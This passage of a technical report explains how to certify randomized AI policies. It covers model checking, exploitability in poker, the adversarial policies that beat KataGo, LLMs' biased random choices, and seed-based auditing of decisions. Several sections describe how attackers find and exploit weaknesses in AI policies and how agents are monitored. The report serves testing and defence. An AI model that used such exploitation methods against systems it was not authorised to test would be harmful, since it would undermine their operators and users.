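In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without its fuel dropping below four units while it carried a passenger. In one run, a network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes, which raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the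 requirement to zero. The edited network presumably made one of its few remaining mistakes in a state that the taxi always passed through. After feedback from the model checker, another edit restored the probability to 1.

Gross also checked whether six networks that always completed two jobs would complete a third. Four always did, and the other two never did. The original requirement ended with the second job, so checking it could not reveal this failure. All these networks were deterministic, and none of the models had more than 16,496 states.

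### Learning the model from recorded runs

Testers have no rulebook from which to write a model of an agent that edits files or browses the web. ProbGuard and AgentGuard, two tools for monitoring language-model agents, instead learn the model from traces, which are records of the steps an agent has taken. Such methods generally group the steps into a manageable number of states, count how often one state follows another and use the frequencies as transition probabilities.

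A model checker treats the learned probabilities as exact unless the tester accounts for their sampling errors. Suppose an agent was in the state "editing files" 400 times and then deleted a file without a backup 12 times. The estimate is 3%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%. If the agent had never done so in 400 visits, the learned chain would contain no such transition, and the model checker would give a failure probability of zero. The true probability per visit could still be as high as 0.75%, which would give a 14% chance of at least one such deletion in a run that visits the state 20 times.

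A learned model is therefore better suited to monitoring than to certifying rare failures. A monitor can be useful if it stops an agent when the risk of failure becomes unusually high, even if its estimate of that risk is inaccurate.

### When the computed probability is wrong

The calculation can be correct even when the model is wrong. In the delivery example, the robot had a 10% chance of coming close to an obstacle at each step. On a busier street where that chance is 30%, the probability of a collision before delivery rises from 4.8% to 13%. If the tester knows only that the chance is between 5% and 30%, an interval model gives a collision probability between 2.4% and 13%. A fixed range is still a poor description of an opponent who reacts to the policy, so the model needs to include that opponent as a player.

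Gross and Spieker's method also assumes that the policy's action depends only on the current state. An agent that remembers earlier events breaks this assumption unless the tester adds the memory to the state. Remembering ten yes-or-no observations can multiply the number of states by 1,024. For a language model that reads the whole conversation before each reply, each conversation is a separate state.

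The policy's random draws also have to match the model. A Markov chain model assumes a new, independent draw at each step. Model checking uses only the stated probabilities, not the draws themselves, so it cannot detect a random number generator that restarts from the same seed every evening.

Even a correct model may be too large to check. Avoidance has 15,625 states, which is the number of ways to place one agent and two obstacles on a grid of 25 cells (25³). Each additional obstacle would multiply the number of states by 25. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of states, the 22-minute calculation would take more than nine hours with a third obstacle and more than nine days with a fourth.

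A tester can check a model by comparing its predictions with real runs. If the delivery model is right, about 48 in 1,000 deliveries should end in a collision, and 80 collisions would be strong evidence against it. When failures are too rare for this comparison, the tester can measure parts of the model separately. For the robot that swerves once in a million times, the tester can count how often obstacles appear, stage swerves on a test track and count how many end in a collision, and read the probability of swerving from the policy. Together, these measurements support a collision rate of one in two million, even though the tester only has to observe common events.

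Errors in the estimates carry over to the computed collision rate. If the true rate of obstacles and the true danger of a swerve are each 20% higher than the tester estimated, the true collision rate will be about 44% higher than the computed one. The calculation also assumes that a swerve on the street is no more dangerous than one on the test track. If the robot tends to swerve when the street is crowded, the true collision rate could be much higher.

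## Testing against an opponent who adapts

The earlier statistics apply only if test conditions and real conditions come from the same distribution, but an opponent picks the conditions where the policy does worst. A refund agent that handles 299 random requests without a failure may still fail every time on one rare kind of request, and an opponent who discovers this can send only that kind. Testing more random requests would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on random requests, but not of the failure rate against this opponent.

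The certifier instead needs a bound on the policy's result against a best response, the opponent strategy that does the most damage to the policy. This bound also covers every other opponent, including one who changes tactics after every run.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a policy plays rock with probability 40%, paper with 30% and scissors with 30%, independently in each round. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

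| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Policy's average result per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | +0.1 |

An opponent who chooses evenly among the three moves gets the average of the rows, so the policy breaks even. A policy that always plays rock would also break even against this opponent, so a tester who plays at random can't tell from the score which policy is safer, even after a million rounds.

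The best response is to play paper every time, which makes the policy lose an average of 0.1 per round. No mixture of moves increases this loss, because a mixture's result is an average of the rows and cannot be worse than the worst row.

Exploitability is how much a policy loses to a best response, compared with the best guaranteed result:

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, σ).

Here u(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against opponent strategy σ, the minimum is over all opponent strategies, and v is the best average result that any policy can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so this policy's exploitability is 0.1, while always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. The guard who stands at door A on 70% of nights has an exploitability of 20 percentage points, because that policy guarantees stopping only 30% of attempts and the best policy guarantees 50%.

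An opponent who doesn't know the probabilities can count the policy's moves and play whatever beats the most common one. After n rounds, rock leads paper by 0.1n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.83√n. After 250 rounds, the average lead is 25 with a standard deviation of 13, and rock is the most common of the three moves about 95% of the time. After only 50 rounds, the opponent already picks paper about 70% of the time and gains about 0.055 per round on average.

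The number of rounds an opponent needs to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of the bias. If the policy played rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the opponent would need roughly 25,000 rounds to be equally sure. But a certifier shouldn't rely on this delay, because an opponent with a copy of the software or a log of old games may not need to watch any rounds.

### Computing the best response exactly

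In a game with three moves, a tester can check every opponent strategy by hand. In a larger game, a program can work backward from the end, choosing the opponent's best action at each decision. This is harder when information is hidden. In poker, the opponent cannot see the policy's cards, so a best response must choose the same action in all situations the opponent cannot tell apart. To choose that action, the program weights each hand the policy might hold by how likely the policy was to play as it did with that hand.

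Bowling, Burch and colleagues did this for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper. They ran a cluster of 200 computers for 68.5 days to calculate a strategy called Cepheus, then computed its exploitability as 0.986 mbb per hand. An mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.

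Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect strategy. They imagine a person who always plays the best response to Cepheus, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61.3 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,300,000 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb). Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives a threshold of about 1 mbb. If Cepheus loses less than this per hand on average, even a perfect opponent has at least a 1 in 20 chance of being behind after a lifetime.

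This threshold measures how hard the weakness is to detect, but a customer may care more about how much it costs. The imaginary opponent would still win about 60,000 big blinds on average over 61.3 million hands. A program that plays thousands of people at once could play that many hands in days, so a certificate should give the exploitability instead of the word "solved".

Matches between programs are a poor substitute for this calculation. Bowling and colleagues measured older programs both ways, in mbb per hand:

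| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, even though Hyperborean was almost twice as exploitable. Cepheus uses a strategy designed to be safe against every opponent and doesn't adapt to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes, so even a near-perfect player is a weak test of exploitability. Luck also obscures the differences. Bowling and colleagues estimate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have a 95% confidence interval of 31 mbb, which is larger than any loss in the table.

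Measuring the finished strategy also protects a certifier from errors in the theory behind it. Cepheus was produced by an algorithm called CFR+, and researchers later found a gap in the proof that CFR+ approaches a perfect strategy. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof. The figure of 0.986 mbb didn't depend on the proof, because Bowling and colleagues had calculated the best response to Cepheus's finished strategy.

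### Making the opponent a player in the model

Model checking can include an opponent in the same way. The model becomes a stochastic game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. The model checker uses the recursion from the previous section, but takes the value that is worst for the policy wherever the opponent chooses.

Suppose a patrol robot guards two doors. On normal nights, it chooses between them with equal probability. Each night there is a 10% chance that its battery is low, in which case it stays near its charger at door A with probability 90%. A warning light shows when the battery is low. An intruder who picks a night and a door at random meets the robot half the time.

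Now suppose the intruder can wait for up to k nights before making a single attempt. On a low-battery night, the intruder tries B and meets the robot only 10% of the time. On a normal night it is better to wait, unless no nights remain. If f(k) is the probability that the robot stops this intruder, then f(1) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and

f(k) = 0.9 f(k − 1) + 0.1 × 0.1.

If the intruder can choose from ten nights, the robot stops the intruder 24% of the time, and if the intruder can choose from 30, only 12%. A tester who simulated random intruders would report 50%.

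The model must also reflect what each player knows when choosing. If the intruder moves after seeing the robot's door, the robot never stops anyone, and if the robot moves after seeing the intruder's door, it stops everyone. The model has to let both players choose at the same time to get the correct value of 50% for a normal night. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) describes algorithms for such games. The algorithms work backward from the last step if the number of steps is limited, and otherwise repeat the calculation to approach the long-run value. The case studies include robot navigation and communication protocols.

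PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM to games in which players move in turn or simultaneously. It can verify a requirement or compute a strategy that meets it, as reactive control improvisation does for requirements that include randomness. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), PRISM-games first constructs the entire game, so it has the same difficulty with large models as other model checkers. A tester who is unsure what an opponent can observe can model one who sees more than is likely. The resulting bound is still valid but may be too pessimistic.

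### Searching for an attacker

When a game is too large to calculate a policy's exploitability exactly, a tester can build an attacker and measure how much it wins against the policy. No attacker that follows the rules can win more on average than a best response, so the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The bound from a weak attacker is of little use, because a stronger attacker may win more.

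Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an attacker for poker in which players choose how much to bet, a game with over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Their method, local best response, starts by treating every hand the program might hold as equally likely. After each action, it updates these probabilities using the program's strategy. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody will bet again. The tester needs the program's action probabilities for every possible hand.

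In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, fewer than 24 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand separated the top three programs in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested two of these programs and two older ones, and found with 97.5% confidence that each could lose more than 3,180 mbb per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. The programs had learned to play a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical, and most of the weakness came from this simplification.

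The same experiments show how easily an attacker can miss a weakness. This table gives the attacker's average winnings in mbb per hand against two competition programs and a "full cards" program, which distinguishes every hand but uses only a few bet sizes:

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Full cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 522 | −424 |
| Two bet sizes, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 4,020 | −536 |
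| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 763 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 3,763 | 2,403 |

Letting the attacker bet in every round reduced its winnings against Hyperborean from 5,062 to 619 mbb per hand, because it bet too much before learning about the other hand. A tester who had tried only that version might have concluded that Hyperborean was safer than folding every hand. Against the full-cards program, the attacker with two bet sizes lost 536 mbb per hand, although an exact best response with the same options would have won 90.

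### Go programs that lose to weak players

Attackers can also learn by trial and error. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need randomness. The attacks exploit errors of judgment rather than bias in random choices, but they also test the assumption that a policy with excellent average results has no serious weakness.

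Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. One attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, that attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the modified version.

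They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games with KataGo set to play better than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it lost the ring. But human amateurs beat the attacker easily, so an ordinary tournament would have ranked it near the bottom.

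KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defense and two others. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The second defense alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third defense replaced KataGo's network with a different type, which also failed to remove the weakness.

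A tester who relied on a library of old attackers would have approved the version that survived nine rounds. Testing against old attackers, like rerunning old seeds, can only reveal known faults. The tester needs to train new attackers against the exact version the developer submitted.

Later research has tried other ways to find weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for situations in which a policy does badly. It takes less computation because it doesn't need to train an attacker, but like any search it can only show that weaknesses exist, not rule them out. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets the attacker remove some of the policy's available actions. In a family of small poker games, the attacker's advantage from choosing which actions to remove, rather than removing them at random, grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states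 to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Testing with random disturbances may therefore understate the danger most in larger games. The result also matters for shielded policies, since an opponent who can trigger the shield can take away actions in a similar way.

### Evaluating airport patrols

Designers of real patrols cannot test them against thousands of attackers. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence on ARMOR, the scheduling program at Los Angeles International Airport.

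Some of the evidence was a calculation showing that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protect the airport better than six teams assigned uniformly at random, if attackers know the probabilities and choose their best response as the model predicts. The result depends on the values that experts gave to each target and type of attack. When the researchers quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. They acknowledge that other changes to the values could alter the schedule completely.

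Laboratory experiments tested whether people behave as the model assumes. Volunteers played a game about pirates guarding treasure and were paid according to their results. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones whether the volunteers knew the pirates' strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. However, volunteers may not choose as real attackers do, and uniform schedules are a weak baseline when some targets are worth much more than others.

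Records from the airport were encouraging but difficult to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate, but nobody knew how many weapons had passed through undetected, and a driver with a gun is not necessarily planning an attack. The airport had also changed several things at once. Before ARMOR, police kept one checkpoint in place all day and followed a repeating sequence. With ARMOR, they moved checkpoints during the day, and a larger budget let them run several, so an increase in arrests could come from the extra checkpoints.

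Police and outside experts praised ARMOR, and officers did not use their power to override its schedules. Experts might notice an obvious mistake, but their approval does not measure how well an attacker could exploit the schedules. Researchers could not observe how many attackers ARMOR had deterred. Switching it on and off to compare results would have been impractical and possibly unethical, and a live exercise with pretend attackers could have endangered the officers.

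Secrecy has limited what outsiders know about later systems. The US Federal Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS, which schedules marshals on flights, but did not release the details. Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* describes a prototype of a more sophisticated system called GUARDS, but does not say how well it resists attackers. A certifier could reasonably approve the claim that ARMOR's schedule is the best available under a stated model, but the evidence does not support a claim about how many attacks it prevents.

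### When the game is too large to solve

A proof can sometimes bound exploitability even if nobody can compute a best response. *DeepStack* (2017), named after a poker program, proves such a bound for a method that recalculates its strategy during play and estimates the value of positions it doesn't explore. After d recalculations, its exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

where T is the number of steps in each calculation, ε limits the error in the estimated values, and k and j are constants that depend on the game. Quadrupling T halves the first part of the bound but leaves the second unchanged. To turn the formula into a number, a certifier needs values for k and j and a proven limit on ε. Measuring the error on a random sample of positions is not enough, because an opponent could steer the game toward the positions with the largest errors.

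Solving a simplified game gives a weaker guarantee. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) reports a poker strategy with an exploitability below 1 mbb per hand if both players use only certain bet sizes. The full-cards program's exploitability was 90 mbb with a few bet sizes, but at least about 2,400 mbb when the attacker could choose from 56. A certificate based on a simplified game is useful only if the opponent cannot make the moves that the designer left out.

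Researchers also test their methods on smaller games for which they can compute exploitability. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) did this with shortened forms of poker. A technique for improving a strategy during play reduced exploitability when the program stayed within the limits of the theory, but increased it in at least one case when the program went beyond them. Such tests can expose a faulty method, but they cannot measure exploitability in the full game, especially if weaknesses grow with the size of the game.

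Without a proof, the tester can state how much effort went into attacking the policy. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. A certificate might state that no attacker won more than 5% of its games after training with up to a quarter of the computing power used to train the policy, and describe what access the attackers had. Once the attacker and policy are frozen, their games follow a fixed distribution and the usual confidence intervals apply. The tester should measure the strongest attacker's win rate in new games, because the games used to choose it tend to overstate that rate. If 20 attackers each have a true win rate of 50%, the luckiest will win about 59 of its first 100 games on average.

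A designer can also limit the total damage without knowing the best response. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors policy favors rock to profit from weak opponents, but switches permanently to choosing all three moves with equal probability once it is 50 points behind. No opponent can then gain more than 50 points on average, however long they play, because the equal choice breaks even on average against everyone. This works only if the designer has a safe fallback policy and can accept its losses. A poker program can always fold, but that loses 750 mbb per hand.

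## Checking the action frequencies and the individual draws

Exploitability calculations assume that the policy draws its actions with the stated probabilities, independently in each round. A software defect can break this assumption by making one action too common or each draw depend on earlier ones. An opponent can exploit either fault, so a tester has to check for both.

Suppose a policy should choose equally often among actions A, B and C, and a log of 300 rounds contains 120 A's, 95 B's and 85 C's. The chi-square test compares each observed count O with the expected count E:

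χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

Each expected count is 100, so the statistic is (400 + 25 + 225)/100 = 6.5. If the draws were independent and the actions equally likely, the statistic would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a tester who uses that limit rejects the policy.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a policy is unbiased. A policy that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each would pass a 300-round test about 40% of the time. Detecting this bias 80% of the time takes about 480 rounds. A very long test can reject a policy for a bias so small that it rarely matters. With a million rounds, it would usually reject a policy that chose one action 33.5% of the time.

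A certifier should decide how much bias is acceptable and calculate a confidence interval. If a policy chooses action A in 120 of 300 rounds, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability of choosing A runs from about 34% to 46%. These rounds are therefore not enough to show that the policy chooses A at most 40% of the time.

### Patterns between rounds

A policy that repeats A, B, C produces exactly 100 of each action in 300 rounds. Its chi-square statistic is zero, the best possible result, even though anyone who has seen one action can predict the next. A statistic of zero is suspicious, because independent draws would give exactly 100 of each action only about once in 360 tests.

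The tester can find this fault by counting pairs of consecutive actions. The 300 rounds contain 299 pairs, and independent draws would produce each of the nine possible pairs about 33 times. The repeating policy produces only AB, BC and CA. A chi-square test on the table of pairs gives a statistic of 598, far above the 5% critical value of 9.49.

A longer pattern can pass this test too. In the repeating sequence AABACBBCC, every action and every pair appears equally often, but an opponent who knows the last two actions can always predict the next one. The tester would have to count groups of three to notice. Each action added to the group triples the number of possible groups, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups of ten.

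Testing whether k outcomes are equally likely takes on the order of √k/ε² samples, where ε is the smallest departure the tester wants to detect. The departure is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. With three actions per step, there are 3¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences, so for ε = 0.1 the formula gives 243/0.01 = 24,300 sequences, or 243,000 rounds.

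The tester needs fewer samples than there are possible sequences because it counts matching pairs of samples. If the policy chooses evenly among the sequences, 24,300 samples should contain about 5,000 matching pairs, with a standard deviation of about 71. A policy at a distance of 0.1 from an even choice would produce at least 5,200 on average. A limit of 5,100 therefore distinguishes the two correctly more than 90% of the time.

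For 20-step sequences, the same formula gives 5.9 million samples, or 118 million rounds. A tester can avoid most of this work by looking only for particular patterns, such as actions that repeat at a fixed interval, but will then miss other patterns.

### Testing samplers with restricted draws

A sampler is a program that draws at random from a set that may be too large to list, such as all the patrol routes that obey certain rules. Suppose a sampler is meant to choose evenly among a billion routes but never picks half of them. A log of 10,000 routes would probably contain no repeats with or without this fault, so counting repeats would not reveal the fault.

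The tester can find the fault quickly by making the sampler choose ten times between two routes, one that the sampler has already drawn and one picked at random, with equal chances, from the full billion. Half the time, the sampler never uses the second route, so it picks the first all ten times. A sampler that chose evenly would pick the same route all ten times only once in 512 attempts. A few such pairs are enough to expose the fault, however many routes there are.

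Barbarik, a program for testing samplers, uses restricted draws of this kind. According to *On Testing of Samplers* (2020), with at least a chosen probability, it accepts a sampler that is close enough to uniform and rejects one that is far from uniform. The guarantee for rejection assumes that the sampler behaves consistently when the tester restricts its choices. A later version, Barbarik2, also handles samplers that should favor some outcomes. Barbarik3, from *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023), groups outcomes whose intended probabilities are within a factor of two of one another. It checks how often the sampler produces outcomes from each group, then looks for differences within the groups.

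This method requires more access than a log provides, because the tester must be able to change which outcomes are permitted. A route planner that accepts extra rules may allow this. A language model probably would not meet the consistency condition, because its prompt would change if it were offered two options instead of many, and that may change its preferences.

### Asking a language model to choose at random

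Language models may choose unevenly among actions even though they sample each token at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the calls.

The model had put almost all the probability on one answer before the software drew a token. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, the most likely token had more than a million times the probability of the next one. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. They also found that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the problem worse. For OLMo-2, an open model, the average total variation distance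 from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage.

The problem is widespread. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) sent 11 models 1,000 separate requests for each of 15 distributions, and ten of the models failed the statistical test for all 15. Asking for all 1,000 numbers in one response helped a little. The best model then passed for 40% of the distributions and the median model for 7%. According to *Failure to Mix* (2025), shuffling such a list and taking one answer from it may not help.

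A policy that the model has worked out correctly can still fail if the model draws from it unreliably. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit them. In 1,024 calls, two of the models inspected the server they chose least often only about 0.1% of the time.

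Showing a model its earlier choices can correct its action frequencies but leave its choices predictable. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models choose between two actions ten times in a row, with even odds. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas independent draws would split evenly in only about 12 of 48. Five of the six models switched actions between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. Like the policy that repeats A, B, C, these five could pass a frequency test even though an opponent could guess most of their choices.

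Pooling results from different prompts can also hide a fixed choice. In one of Foster's games, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because he had varied the order of the actions, each was chosen half the time overall, but an opponent who knew the order could predict every choice. Testers should therefore repeat each exact prompt and test the results for each one separately.

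### Drawing outside the model

Giving the models an external random number generator nearly solved the problem when Foster told them which probabilities to use. He tested nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. The table gives the average error in percentage points, along with the error that exact random draws would show from chance alone:

| Model | Without a generator | With a generator | Expected from chance |
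|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The generator helped less when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves in a game. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the payoffs were symmetric, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Four of the six models remained exploitable. In the replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 often calculated the right mixture and then gave reasons for choosing a single action.

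The generator can also fail. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run short programs to make their draws. The programs usually set no seed, and they gave the same results each time the environment restarted, possibly because the environment fixed the seed. The guard's generator, which restarts every evening, has the same fault. Telling the models to take a seed from the current time helped, but some did not do so, and calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest a generator that keeps its state between calls.

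*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a method that needs no external generator. The model writes a random-looking string and calculates its choice from the characters, for example by adding their numerical codes and checking whether the sum is odd. Combining characters reduces bias. If each code is odd with probability 70%, independently, the sum of five codes is odd with probability 50.5%. The method brought several models' choices close to the requested frequencies. But it still relies on the model to produce varied strings, and a tester can't inspect that process as easily as an ordinary generator.

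In a safer design, the model outputs the probabilities and ordinary software makes the draw. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described distributions with an average error of 0.03 in total variation distance, compared with 0.52 when it sampled from them. The model cannot skip the draw, and a tester can check the probabilities and the random number generator separately.

### How gambling regulators and NIST test random sources

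Gambling regulators have certified random number generators for years. A US federal gaming rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the numbers to be random both individually and in the combinations used in a game. Its example is a bingo prize for which all 17,259,390 combinations of five numbers out of 75 must be equally likely. By the earlier formula, testing the combinations for a distance of 0.1 would take about 415,000 draws of five numbers, whereas testing the 75 numbers individually would take under 1,000.

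The rule requires generators to pass statistical tests at a 99% confidence level. The tests may include chi-square, a runs test for recurring patterns and a test of serial correlation, the relation between successive results. A test at the 99% level is easier to pass than one at 95%. For three actions, the chi-square limit rises from 5.99 to 9.21, so the log with 120 A's would pass. The higher level rejects fewer good generators, but the tester needs more data to catch bad ones.

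Statistical tests are only part of the process. In *Gaming Device Control Programs*, Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, also forbids the random source to depend on bet size or the history of play. A tester who examined only the generator could miss such a dependence. Under Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-19* (2026), a draft standard for online gaming, the testing laboratory normally receives the source code and must be able to confirm that this code produces exactly the program submitted for certification.

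The conversion from random numbers to game results also needs testing. Suppose a generator produces each whole number from 0 to 255 with equal probability, and a game divides the number by 100 and keeps the remainder. Three numbers give each result from 0 to 55, but only two give each result from 56 to 99, so each lower result is 50% more likely than each higher one. Under Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements* (2018), laboratories test generators against GLI-11, the company's standard for gaming devices. A certified generator needs a new submission if a game uses numbers outside the range already tested.

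The UK regulator prescribes less about methods. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), which cover random outcomes in RTS 7, set out principles without being "overly prescriptive" about how companies meet them. This leaves room for new designs, but certifiers then have to justify their choice of tests.

NIST's SP 800-22 is a set of 15 statistical tests for generators used in cryptography. NIST (2010) warns that no set of statistical tests can "absolutely certify" a generator and that testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the study of how an attacker might break it. *SP 800–22 and GM/T 0005–2012 Tests* argues that NIST should withdraw the document because even the weakest pseudorandom generators easily pass. NIST decided in 2022 to revise it instead. *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) reports imprecise constants and incorrect examples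 in the document, and problems in its software.

A random number generator can pass statistical tests and still be predictable if it has too few seeds. Suppose it has 65,536 possible seeds and an opponent has a copy of the algorithm. Each observed choice among three actions eliminates about two-thirds of the remaining seeds, so after 15 rounds the opponent will almost certainly have found the right one and can predict every later choice.

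NIST's recommendation SP 800-90B covers entropy sources, which supply the unpredictable input used to seed a generator. Testing the source can show how hard the seed is to guess, but not whether the policy turns the generator's draws into actions correctly. A certifier therefore also needs evidence about the generator and the final action frequencies.

### Auditing one past decision

Frequency tests cannot settle a dispute about a single decision. Suppose an airport searches 10% of passengers at random, and one passenger suspects that an officer singled her out. A search rate of exactly 10% doesn't show whether her selection was random. The airport can make each selection checkable by committing to a seed in advance:

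1. Before the day begins, the airport picks a long random seed and publishes its hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the seed but nobody can practically reverse. It also publishes the selection rule.
2. For each passenger, the software computes a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and the booking number. It selects the passenger if the number is below 0.10.
3. After the day ends, the airport reveals the seed. The passenger checks that it matches the published hash, then recomputes her number.

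The airport cannot substitute another seed afterward, because its hash would not match. But it could cheat before publishing the hash by trying seeds until one selects a particular passenger, which would take ten tries on average. Selecting five particular passengers would take about 100,000 tries, which a computer can do quickly. To prevent this, the software can combine the seed with a number the airport doesn't control, such as the result of a public lottery held after it publishes the hash. The booking numbers must also be final before the lottery, or the airport could change them to get the result it wants.

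*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes technical tools for overseeing automated decisions, such as which taxpayers to audit. An article published by the London School of Economics explains that cryptography can make random choices reproducible while keeping them unpredictable to the people who run the software. Online gambling companies call designs that let players check individual results "provably fair", and the 2026 draft of GLI-19 has a section on them.

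Revealing the seed exposes every draw made from it, so the airport needs a new seed each day. If the selection rule must stay secret, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the airport followed the rule without disclosing what the rule is. A separate work, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, describes a system that combines such proofs with advance commitments. An auditor should treat a refusal to reveal the seed or provide a proof as a failed audit, since the airport could otherwise hide decisions it had altered.

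A successful audit shows that the airport followed its rule, but the rule may still be unfair. If only passengers on certain flights enter the draw, the selection is biased even when every draw is correct. Kim (2017) makes this objection to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that randomization cannot rule out bias because the causes often lie outside the code.

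### Checking sampled text with a shared seed

Auditing a language model's decision is harder because rounding differences can change its output even when the seed is the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by measuring how far each token departs from the one a trusted copy of the model would choose with the same seed. Its method, Token-DiFR, uses a common way of sampling in which the software adds random noise, determined by the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

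Suppose a model chooses among three actions, each written as one token, and the provider claims that it chose "search":

| Action | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| Release | −1.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Refer | −1.61 | 0.30 | −1.31 |

The trusted copy chooses "release", and the total for "search" is 0.79 lower. If rounding normally changes the totals by less than 0.05, rounding cannot explain the provider's claim. A gap of 0.01 would prove nothing, because rounding could have led an honest provider's server to choose either token.

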